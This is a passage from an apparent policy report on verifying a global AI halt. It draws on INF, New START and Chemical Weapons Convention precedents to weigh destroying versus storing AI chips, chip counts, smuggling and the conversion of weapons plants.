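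Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. According to Lajoie, the SS-25's second stage differed from the SS-20's by less than six inches. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm whenever a vehicle left the plant, and an infrared device compared the outline of each load with that of an SS-20. The Americans could have a canister opened and look inside eight times a year. They were also about to install an X-ray machine to detect any SS-20 hidden in a shell that looked like an SS-25. Lajoie did not think the Soviets were likely to cheat this way at their one plant with 30 resident Americans, but he wanted to rule it out.

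The Hercules plant also continued to make other rocket motors. The Americans put a double fence around the part of the plant that had made Pershing motors, and anything large enough to contain a Pershing motor had to leave through the main gate. Soviet inspectors watched two more exits for smaller items.

A fab that had switched from AI chips to phone chips would resemble Votkinsk, since it would make a permitted product on much the same machines. Size would not help inspectors at its gate much, because a worker could carry an AI chip out in a bag. They would probably have to track the wafers inside the building.

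Inspectors could visit only the places on the treaty's declared list, which in the Soviet case meant 133 sites and activities. They could not search elsewhere for hidden missiles. For everything off the list, the United States relied on satellites and other intelligence, which Lajoie considered far more important than the inspections.

### What INF left in place

The protocol covers missiles, canisters, launchers and their support structures, but not nuclear devices, guidance systems, design offices or factories. The treaty banned production of the listed missiles, but the plants at Votkinsk and Magna remained in business with experienced workers. The Soviet Union could turn an SS-20 base into an SS-25 base if it notified the Americans.

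Some of the warheads lasted far longer than the missiles. In May 1991, crews sawed up the last of the American cruise missiles that carried the W84 warhead. The United States did not report that it had disposed of its remaining W84s until a plan for fiscal year 2025, according to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of the annual estimate by Hans Kristensen and colleagues. Disposing of all 400 took about 15 years.

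A state that wanted such missiles again therefore had to build new missiles and launchers, but it could use existing designers, plants and nuclear material. The INF Treaty probably lengthened rebuild time less than the scale of the destruction suggests.

### New START's choice between elimination and conversion

New START set limits instead of banning a type of weapon. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to stop a country from keeping many spare launchers for a sudden breakout. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but the two sides tracked them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

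Under New START, a country could take a weapon off the count by destroying it. In 2024 the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles and eight first stages of Trident II missiles (State Department, 2025). It eliminated five of these 14 through the treaty's elimination procedures, launched three in tests, and fired the other six on the ground. A country could presumably learn something from a missile while using it up, whereas INF did not allow a launch to serve as a test.

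The owner could instead convert a launcher or bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and it then no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. The other side had a right to confirm the result, and the owner had to demonstrate the conversion if the method was ambiguous.

The protocol accepted any of several methods for taking a submarine's missile tube out of use. A country could make the tube too small for any of its missiles, for example by pouring in concrete, or remove equipment needed for a launch. The United States removed equipment from 56 tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines. Crews took out the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a blog by the analyst Pavel Podvig.

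The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers. Workers removed a switch that enables the nuclear weapons, along with its connection box. They also fitted a plate to block the switch, removed cable connectors and capped the wires. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* takes this list from a 2018 Russian letter of complaint.

### Russia's complaint about conversion

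In February 2018, on the day the limits took effect, Russia announced that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unusable for nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had left out four training silos by renaming them. Russia counted all 101 items as American excess over the limits, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), a Russian state media account.

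According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the United States did not deny that it could reopen the tubes, but replied that the treaty did not require irreversibility and that Russian inspectors could check the tubes while it was in force. Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point and that the United States should pour concrete into the tubes. He became less sure when a reader showed him that the protocol allowed the removal of gas generators. He sided with the United States on the training silos because they cannot launch anything.

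New START's rules were looser than those of START I, signed in 1991. START I's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* required inspectors to watch the destruction of mobile missiles. Podvig understands that New START left out specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of the old ones.

The American reply also depended on the treaty surviving. Russia closed its bases to inspectors in August 2022, complaining that sanctions and visa problems prevented its own teams from inspecting American ones. It suspended the treaty in February 2023 and could then no longer check whether the bolts were still in place. Since February 2026, the United States has been free to remove them.

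Fitting slow network links to AI clusters would have the same weakness, because inspectors could confirm the change only while the owner let them in.

The United States does not appear to have reopened the tubes so far. In October 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still listed 20 working tubes on each submarine. The navy plans to build 12 submarines of the next class, with only 16 tubes each. This will reduce the fleet from 336 tubes, as originally built, to 192. The reduction will be much harder to undo than the New START conversions, because adding tubes would require a different hull. The United States will have made it by replacing old submarines, without destroying anything under a treaty.

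### Stored warheads and reloading

A long-range missile can often carry more warheads than its owner puts on it. New START counted the warheads on missiles but not those in storage, so a country could meet the limit by taking some off and storing them.

In February 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads available for use, according to Topwar. About 1,370 were on ballistic missiles, 300 at domestic bomber bases and 100 at air bases in Europe. The other 1,930 were in storage as a hedge, and the government plans to retire several hundred of them by 2030.

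Reloading would be fairly quick compared with building new missiles, but there is little public information about how quick. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) says only that the stored warheads could be deployed "relatively quickly". The US Air Force has said it could put multiple warheads on its land-based missiles if ordered to, and restoring the bombers would be somewhat easier, according to The War Zone.

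The timetable for restoring the bombers is firmer. A law passed in 2024 allows the Air Force to restore them once New START has ended. If the government gives the order, the work must begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and end by December 31, 2029, though it may take far less time than that. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports an Air Force estimate of $4.5 million for about 30 aircraft, or $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 program called the work "relatively easy".

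Scappatura and Tanter calculate that the 46 already nuclear-capable bombers could carry 920 cruise missiles, and that 76 could carry 1,520. But the United States has only about 500 such missiles for its B-52s, so restoring the bombers would just spread those missiles over more aircraft.

An AI agreement that counted only chips in operation would leave the same gap as New START did with warheads.

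### How the treaties ended

INF ended in a dispute over a new missile. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian violations. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later, on August 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). By the American account, Russia had already fielded a prohibited missile, so the six months' notice gave the United States no warning that such missiles were returning.

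Two former directors of the American inspection agency argued in Defense One (2020) that failed inspections were not the reason INF ended. They may be right, since the inspectors' job was to confirm that old missiles were destroyed, and they did. But the right to inspect had lapsed by the time of the dispute, and a factory could build a different missile without restoring any of the destroyed ones.

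New START expired on February 5, 2026. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but that Trump called it a "badly negotiated deal" and wanted a new treaty. Russia announced that neither side was still bound, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

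The six months passed without a replacement. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject. Russia's envoy in Geneva had complained in July that the United States was ready to use its reserve nuclear capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). By November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, also from Sputnik), but this was far short of a new limit.

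When New START expired, the United States and Russia each had about 1,700 deployed warheads, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). This exceeds the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were ready for it. Any later increase will be hard to detect. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group that studies arms control, expected that without inspections each country could still count the other's missiles and bombers from afar but would become less certain about its warheads. While the treaty was in force, the two countries also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of movements and other changes.

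### Why destruction was cheap to verify

Before INF took effect, officials expected the inspection agency to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, including for monitoring factory gates and escorting Soviet visitors. Watching the destruction took a small part of this effort. The United States sent 129 teams to the Soviet Union for this. If each team had ten people and stayed for ten days, they spent about 35 person-years there. Thirty people monitoring the factory gate at Votkinsk for 13 years would have spent 390 person-years.

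Destruction took less effort to verify than storage or conversion because inspectors only had to confirm it once, while a stored missile or converted launcher needs repeated visits for as long as the agreement lasts. The INF missiles were also large and easy to identify by size, so inspectors needed tape measures and scales more than laboratories. Each side could bring its missiles to a few sites and destroy them in batches.

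The INF Treaty's complete ban also made verification easier, because a single SS-20 missile anywhere after the deadline would have been a violation. Under New START, inspectors had to work out whether a permitted missile carried one warhead or several, which is harder to see and involves more secrets.

Verification was easier partly because the owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance system before a missile was destroyed, so the parties did not have to agree on how to examine secret parts or prove that they were genuine. This also let the owner keep the parts that were hardest to replace. Negotiators for an AI halt could not copy that arrangement, because the processors are the parts they would most need to destroy.

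## Should AI chips be destroyed or stored?

If governments destroyed every AI chip in the world but left the chip factories running, the factories could replace them all in about a year. They could make enough for one frontier training run within days. Destroying chips delays a rebuild much more once production has stopped. Until then, storing them instead shortens the rebuild only a little and is easier to undo if the halt turns out to be a mistake.

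### Sealing, locking and shredding

Crews could seal chips in their racks, move them to a warehouse, lock them electronically or shred them. Nobody has tried any of this on a large number of AI chips, so the return times in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to return to use | What inspectors must do | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals in the data center, power cut | Days | Watch the seals for as long as the halt lasts | The chips' services, until the seals come off |
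| Seals in a warehouse | Weeks to months | Check the contents against a list, then watch the seals | The same, plus the cost of moving the chips |
| Electronic lock | Minutes with the key, unknown without it | Test the lock and look for ways around it | The chips' services, until someone opens the lock |
| Shredding | As long as it takes to make and install new chips | Check the chips and watch once | The chips and their services |

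Storing chips in a warehouse delays a restart mainly because crews would have to reinstall them. A hundred thousand chips fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. At an assumed rate of 200 servers a day, reinstalling them would take about two months. Storing the chips in another country would lengthen the delay, since a state that quit the halt would have to persuade the host to return them.

An electronic lock would disable chips without anyone having to move them. But inspectors can only show that the lock works, not that the owner has no way around it, and today's chips probably have security flaws. A command that burned out part of each chip would disable it permanently, but shredding would be simpler because inspectors wouldn't have to test the chips to make sure they no longer worked.

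Nobody can use a chip in a warehouse, so while storage lasts, users lose as much as they would if the chips had been destroyed. Scher and colleagues would avoid this loss by leaving most chips running under inspection.

### How stored chips age

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-center chips probably last three to six years, though its *AI Chip Sales* describes the exact lifetimes of AI hardware as controversial. Those chips run hot for most of the day, so chips stored in a dry warehouse would probably last longer, although connectors and other parts can still decay. If 5 percent of stored chips failed each year, about 60 percent would still work after ten years. A state that had stored a million chips would then have about 600,000 working ones, far more than it needs for a frontier training run.

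Stored chips would become outdated before they stopped working. In its sales data, Epoch AI counts Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, as equivalent to 2.5 H100s, which came out only two years earlier. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, projected that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a new chip would be 4.5 times as fast as one that had spent five years in storage. According to Epoch AI, a generation of Nvidia chips typically falls below half of the company's total installed computing power about four years after its introduction.

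Stored chips become outdated only if someone keeps making better ones. If a halt also closed chip factories, the stored chips would remain among the best in the world, and a state could still use them years later. In a long halt, waiting for chips to become outdated therefore can't substitute for destroying them.

### How many chips there are and what they are worth

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 20.7 million AI chips from 2022 to October 2025, with the computing power of 18.1 million H100s. The chips cost about $304 billion in total at the prices of the time.

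The stock has grown quickly since then. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chipmakers had sold 16.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025, and at that growth rate the total would reach about 43 million a year later. Projecting sales forward from the end of 2025 gives 42 million, so the estimate is probably close, though it doesn't subtract chips that owners have already scrapped.

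In 2025, buyers paid an average of about $13,800 per H100-equivalent. Replacing 43 million at that price would cost about $590 billion, not counting servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data center cost $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 for each. At that rate, the 43 million chips and their data centers would be worth about $2.2 trillion, but the buildings and power equipment would survive if crews shredded only the chips.

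The United States would bear most of the loss if countries destroyed all their AI chips. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI, so the United States would give up about seven times as much as China.

Destroying all AI chips would take away chatbots, coding assistants and other businesses that run on rented hardware. Ending frontier training would not require most of that loss, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing power isn't used by the top labs. Five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71 percent of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Google and Meta divide their chips among their frontier labs, cloud customers and other AI applications, but outsiders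 can't determine the proportions well.

The price of the chips gives a rough minimum for the value of these services. If chips worth $590 billion last three to six years, the services have to earn between $100 billion and $200 billion a year to cover the cost of replacing the chips. Users may value the services at much more than that.

Governments could reduce the loss by destroying the oldest chips first. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore run more agents per H100-equivalent. An agreement that kept them could preserve more services with less total computing power, but they would also be better for a secret training run.

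### How fast running fabs could replace the stock

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every D months. Over the next D months, the factories then make as much as everyone already owns. If governments destroyed the whole stock and production kept growing on trend, the factories would replace it in D months. If production stayed at today's level, replacement would take somewhat longer:

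time to replace = stock / monthly output = D / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × D

The factor of 1.44 arises because a stock that doubles every D months is growing by about 0.69/D of its size each month, and 1/0.69 is about 1.44.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The estimate covers sales, but under steady growth the stock doubles at the same rate. With D at nine months, the factories would replace the stock in 9 months if output kept growing at the trend rate, or in 13 months if it stayed at today's level. An older Epoch AI estimate, with data going back to 2022, put D at seven months, which would give replacement times of 7 and 10 months.

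Shipment data give a similar answer. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a comparison of chip vendors, puts shipments at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, replacing the 20.2 million sold through 2025 would take thirteen and a half months.

But a state that quits needs only enough chips for one large cluster, not a replacement for the whole stock. The next table uses the same quarter's shipments to compare what all chipmakers together could supply with what Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could supply alone.

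| Computing power needed | All chipmakers | Huawei alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2 days | 2.3 months |
| 1.1 million, the computing power of the largest known data center | 22 days | 25 months |
| 20.2 million, everything sold through 2025 | 13.5 months | 38 years |

The middle row is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, it has overtaken New Carlisle in computing power but not in electrical power. The first row matters most for a halt because 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the largest published training run in about two months.

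No state controls the world's entire output of AI chips. The United States would depend on Taiwan for most of its chips, and Huawei might not keep up its pace without foreign parts. The figures also assume that the factories are still making AI chips when the state quits the agreement. If the agreement allowed them to make only other products, the state would first have to switch production back.

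Destroying chips instead of storing them would delay a rebuild by roughly the time needed to make new ones, since new and stored chips take about as much work to install. That is a few days for a country that can buy from all the major chipmakers and a little over two months for China on its own. Governments would have to destroy hardware worth about $590 billion to gain this extra delay.

Destruction would still limit how big a project could become in its first months. A state with millions of stored chips could use them all for one enormous training run or for many experiments at once, but if it had shredded them, it would have to wait for new ones to be delivered. Other governments could watch the factories for unusual orders, but only if they knew how many chips the factories normally shipped and to whom.

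### The draft treaty's missing annex

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats a decommissioned chip as a working one until its destruction is certified. The technical annex that would explain how to destroy chips and certify the result has not yet been written.

Without the rule, owners could easily hide chips by claiming to have scrapped them. Chipmakers sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023, and many of those chips are old enough for their owners to have replaced them. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. If owners claimed, without proof, to have scrapped half of the chips from those two years, inspectors would not know whether nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents had gone to a recycler or a hidden data center.

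The procedure below is an inference from two existing practices. Companies that destroy hard drives typically record each serial number, shred the drive and issue a certificate. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors identified each missile and then watched it being destroyed.

The owner of the AI chips would first submit a list of serial numbers, and inspectors would compare it with the manufacturer's sales records. Technicians should then switch on a random sample of the chips, read any identifier stored inside each one and measure its speed, because a dishonest owner could put the right label on the wrong chip, or hand over broken chips and keep the good ones.

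Inspectors could test a small sample. If one chip in a hundred is fake, testing 300 random chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If one in a thousand is fake, the same chance requires testing 3,000. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the batch contains a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But one in a thousand of the 20.7 million chips sold by October 2025 would still be more than 20,000 fakes, so inspectors would want the larger sample.

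The crew would then shred the chips while inspectors watched. An AI processor is roughly an inch across, so a machine that cut it into pieces a few millimeters wide would leave nothing worth repackaging. Inspectors could weigh the scrap to check that nobody had removed any chips on the way to the machine, and send samples to a laboratory. The chips would come off the inventory only after both sides had signed the record.

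Shredding a finished AI chip would destroy both its processor and its high-bandwidth memory, but factories also hold memory stacks and processors that have not yet been joined. Because memory is expensive and scarce, a state that kept these parts could make new AI chips much more easily. The annex would have to count them too, or require their destruction.

Boards and power supplies are easier to replace, and crews could recycle most of them, but inspectors would need to see the processors removed first. Drives that hold model weights would go through a separate process, because their owners would want to erase them before anyone else handled them. The chips contain fewer secrets than a missile's guidance system, since high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

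Destroying AI chips would involve far more items than any missile treaty has. Crews destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty in about three years. If ten sites each shredded 10,000 chips a day, they would need about seven months to destroy the 20.7 million chips. Chipmakers shipped almost 30,000 chips a day in the third quarter of 2025, and if they continued at that rate, the sites would need nearly ten months to catch up.

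### How many chips could inspectors find?

Crews can destroy or store only the chips that someone has declared or found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its map covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, in September 2026. Epoch AI looks for sites in company announcements and news reports, then studies satellite images and building permits. Most of the remaining chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has tried to hide.

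Plan A expects governments to find 98.5 percent of AI chips. At that rate, about 650,000 of today's 43 million H100-equivalents would still be missing. The 98.5 percent estimate depends on access to records that outsiders don't have. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is far too imprecise to catch an owner who fails to report 2 percent of its chips. Inspectors would need the chipmakers' invoices and the customers' delivery records.

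Chips can go missing after delivery even when the sales records are accurate. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China, but it shows how a company could pass a sales audit and still fail a physical count.

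The same study estimates total smuggling into China in two ways. The first adds up the chips in public allegations of diversion, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The researchers guess that investigators catch about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each one handles, which gives 700,000.

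Combining the two gives the median of 660,000 mentioned earlier, about 3 percent of the world's stock. A ChinaTalk analyst had estimated 452,000, with a range that overlaps most of Epoch AI's. C4ADS (2026) studied only six months of government records and judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" how many chips smugglers have diverted.

Owners of smuggled chips in China might declare them under an agreement if Beijing offered an amnesty and compensation, since selling the chips is legal inside the country. The larger danger is that a government could buy chips from the same market to hide them from inspectors.

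A country can also use chips located elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including chips its companies rent abroad. Inspectors would find those rented chips listed in the host country's declaration. China could not easily use them for a secret training run after quitting the agreement, because the host could cut off its access.

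Consumer hardware is the hardest part to count. The sales totals cover five big designers of dedicated AI chips and leave out gaming graphics cards and the chips in self-driving cars. Gaming is a smaller business for Nvidia than data centers, which Epoch AI says have brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue since 2024, but gaming cards are in millions of homes. Collecting them would require the kind of intrusive search that Krueger hopes to avoid by dismantling the industry.

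Most gaming cards could probably stay where they are. They have less memory than data-center chips and much slower connections to each other, which makes it hard to train a large model on thousands of them. They are more useful for small experiments and for running finished models. An agreement could leave individual cards alone and require registration of large collections. For example, 160 cards, each with a tenth of an H100's speed, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would also have to watch new gaming cards, because a chip designer could otherwise sell a powerful AI chip as a gaming product.

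### The case for storage

Storage makes it easier to correct a mistake. If governments learned after five years that researchers had made AI safe, or that the danger was smaller than they had feared, they could put the surviving chips back into use within months. Owners would also object less to having their chips stored than destroyed, and governments would not have to compensate them for $590 billion of hardware at once, though they would still owe something for lost business.

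A reserve could also help keep the chip factories closed by supplying spares, much as Iran's stored centrifuges reduced its need for new ones. Suppose states kept a tenth of the chips in use, replaced them every five years and stored the rest. Even if 5 percent of the stored chips failed each year, the reserve would last more than 20 years. If the stored chips were shredded instead, states would eventually have to either end the permitted services or make new AI chips.

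States might also want the reserve for their own protection. If one of them cheated with hidden chips, the others could restart their stored chips and try to catch up. If they had destroyed their chips, they would have fewer ways to respond.

People who favor destruction would reply that if a country can bring stored chips back into use within months to respond to cheating, it can restart the race just as quickly, perhaps because a new government has changed its mind or has misread what a rival is doing. Seals also protect the chips only while inspectors have access, which Iran cut back in 2022.

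The objection that the halt might be a mistake depends on whether chip factories are still running. If they are, destroying chips does little to slow a state that quits, but governments that reversed the halt could also buy new chips within about a year. If production has ended, destruction adds years both to a quitting state's rebuild and to a joint recovery from a mistaken halt. Which measure someone prefers will depend largely on how much they fear a state quitting and how much they fear a mistaken halt.

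Governments that can't agree on whether to destroy or store their AI chips could first stop production and put the chips in storage, which would also give them time to look for missing ones. If they later decided to shred the reserve, nobody could replace it within a year. Shredding the chips before stopping production would destroy the reserve while factories could still replace it.

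## How were chemical weapons factories put out of use?

If governments stopped AI chip production, they would still have to decide what to do with the factories. States faced the same decision with their chemical weapons plants, and they demolished most of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to give up these plants as well as the weapons. Fourteen states declared 97 plants. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses, according to the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025). The organisation carries out inspections for the convention's 193 members.

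These figures cover only the plants that states declared. Syria hid part of its program for more than a decade, and every country with a chemical industry still has ordinary plants that it might adapt to make weapons.

### From declaration to demolition

OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, sets out the procedure. A state first declares where each plant is, what it made and how much it could make in a year. If a plant is still standing, the state also lists its buildings, specialized equipment and spare parts. The state must also declare any production equipment it has sent to or received from other countries since 1946, which helps inspectors trace machines that are no longer at the plant.

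Next, the state closes the plant. Workers disconnect the control equipment and utilities, fit solid plates over pipe openings so that nobody can add or remove chemicals, and block the roads and railways that heavy vehicles would use. After that, the state may do maintenance only for safety and may not replace any process equipment.

Inspectors then check the inventory and install seals and other devices that would reveal renewed production or missing equipment. They can return up to four times a year at 48 hours' notice. If the OPCW thinks the plant is not fully inactive, it can ask the state for further measures. If the state refuses, the two sides have to negotiate.

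| Step | Deadline for a founding member |
|---|---|
| Close the plant | 90 days after the convention takes effect |
| Admit the first inspectors | Between 90 and 120 days |
| Have the agreed seals in place | 240 days |
| Begin destruction | 1 year |
| Finish any conversion to peaceful use | 6 years |
| Finish destruction | 10 years, or 5 for plants that did not make Schedule 1 chemicals |

Schedule 1 is the convention's strictest list of chemicals and includes nerve agents such as sarin.

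At least 180 days before demolition begins, the state submits a plan that explains how inspectors will check each item on the inventory. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states, has to agree to the plan, but if the council and the state can't agree on verification, demolition goes ahead with inspectors and monitoring instruments on site throughout. A disagreement about one method of destruction also isn't allowed to delay the rest of the work. The dispute between the United States and Russia over how to dispose of plutonium shows why such a rule is useful.

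Inspectors watch the demolition and confirm that crews have destroyed every item on the inventory. They then remove their seals and instruments, and regular inspections of the site end.

The convention also sets the pace of destruction, so that no state falls far behind the others while it disarms. States whose production capacity exceeded an agreed level had to destroy the excess in equal steps by the end of the eighth year. When a state destroyed a plant to meet its target, it also had to destroy any plant that supplied the first one or loaded its chemicals into munitions. If states applied this method to AI chips, the United States would have to make most of the early cuts, because it has most of the chips.

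### Specialized and standard equipment

Much of a chemical weapons plant consists of things any chemical company might own. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore divides equipment and buildings into two classes.

| | Specialized | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Reactors and separators on the main production line, anything that touches the weapon chemical, machines that fill munitions, and special filters, control panels and spare parts | Production equipment in general use in the chemical industry, and equipment for fire-fighting, security, medical care and communications |
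| Buildings | Buildings that contain specialized equipment set up for production, or that have features ordinary chemical buildings lack | Buildings constructed to normal industry standards |

The definition of specialized equipment depends on use as well as design. A reactor made of high-nickel alloy to resist corrosion could count because of its material, and a common steel reactor counts if it was on the main production line. A similar rule for chipmaking equipment could cover a widely sold machine if it had been used to make AI chips.

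A state that destroys a plant has to destroy both classes, including the fire-fighting equipment. If it converts the plant instead, the distinction determines what it can keep. The distinction also applies to factories that made the non-chemical parts of munitions. Their owners had to destroy the moulds and metal-forming dies designed for these parts, but they could use the buildings and standard equipment for other purposes.

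### How a state could keep a plant

FAS's *Article V*, a copy of the convention's article on production plants, allows conversion only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". A state that wanted to convert an idle plant had to give its reasons, including its economic needs, and explain how it would prevent the plant from serving as standby capacity for weapons. Inspectors visited the plant, the Executive Council made a recommendation, and the conference of all members decided. If any member objected, consultations followed for up to 90 days.

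To turn a nerve agent plant into a medicine factory, a government would have to destroy the reactors, filling machines, special air filters and all the spare parts made for them. It would also have to remove any features that distinguished the buildings from ordinary ones. It could keep the remaining structures, the laboratory and any general-purpose equipment that had never touched the agent. The new factory could not make, process or use chemicals on the convention's two strictest lists, and it would need the council's permission to make other highly toxic ones.

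For ten years after the OPCW certifies a plant's conversion, inspectors can enter it at any time, see every area and take samples. The state also reports each year on what the plant does. After that, the council decides what checks should continue. Inspectors therefore make many more visits to a converted plant than to the site of a demolished one.

OPCW inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024, 20 years after the country joined the convention. Libya joined after the original deadline for conversions, but a later addition to the rules gives late joiners their own six-year deadline. On that timetable, Libya would have finished by 2010 and inspectors' guaranteed access would have ended by 2020, so either the conversions ran late or the council extended the checks. In an undated summary, India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, counts seven of the 23 converted plants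 as still under monitoring.

Conversion let states keep buildings and equipment that they could use for something else. Some plants had switched to civilian products before the convention took effect, and demolishing them would have closed working businesses. These plants could keep operating while members considered requests to convert them, provided the state certified that the specialized equipment and buildings were inactive and out of use.

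The convention also limits how easily a conversion can be reversed. According to FAS, a converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. If a state temporarily used a plant to destroy old weapons, restarting weapons production there had to take at least as long as it would at a closed plant under maintenance. Both rules compare one plant with another, so negotiators did not have to agree on a rebuild time in months. An AI agreement could use similar comparisons where nobody can calculate the rebuild time reliably.

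### The 97 plants and who paid for them

Syria declared 27 of the plants and destroyed all of them. The other 70 belonged to Bosnia and Herzegovina, China, France, India, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Libya, Russia, Serbia, the United Kingdom, the United States and one country that the OPCW does not name. These 13 states destroyed 47 plants and converted the other 23, about a third, although conversion was supposed to be exceptional.

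Founding members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had until 2007 to destroy or convert their chemical weapons factories. By early 2013, states had destroyed or converted 64 of the 70 plants. One participating country is not publicly named, which suggests that a state can admit inspectors while keeping its role secret from the public. A similar option might make an AI agreement easier to accept for governments that want to hide where their chips are.

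Each state pays to destroy its own plants. It also pays for inspections, including those of converted plants, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. A state that chose conversion therefore kept part of the plant but took on the cost of at least ten more years of verification. This cost can be modest. The two Libyan inspections in 2024 took 25 inspector-days, out of 3,530 for all OPCW inspections and missions that year.

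The convention leaves each government to settle with any private owners. Krueger's proposal to compensate chip companies would add a much larger expense, because chip factories are profitable businesses.

### What Syria left out of its declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. American intelligence estimated that a suspected chemical attack near Damascus had killed more than 1,000 people, though the Syrian government denied responsibility. The chemicals that Syria declared left the country in 2014, and other members hosted their destruction.

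The declaration was incomplete. Under questioning from inspectors, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research and development sites, activities involving six more chemical agents and many munitions. The OPCW found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not, and in 2021 members suspended its voting rights. Its declared chemicals had left the country in 2014, so to carry out the 2017 attacks it must have kept some chemicals back or made or acquired more.

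President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search more widely. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 Syria had declared, may have been involved in the weapons program. By May 2026, inspectors had visited over 20 and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. They had also found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army was investigating.

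That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Syria*, which covers a Security Council briefing, reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack. France's delegate warned that the discovery was only beginning to show how much Syria had hidden. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

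In July 2026 OPCW members restored Syria's rights, and in August inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 chemical bombs, the first Syrian munitions whose destruction they had confirmed since 2014. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 official documents by the time OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior visited Damascus in October. She called it urgent to assess the sites that posed the greatest risk of weapons spreading. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report from the Syrian state news agency, says she praised Syria's cooperation again in November.

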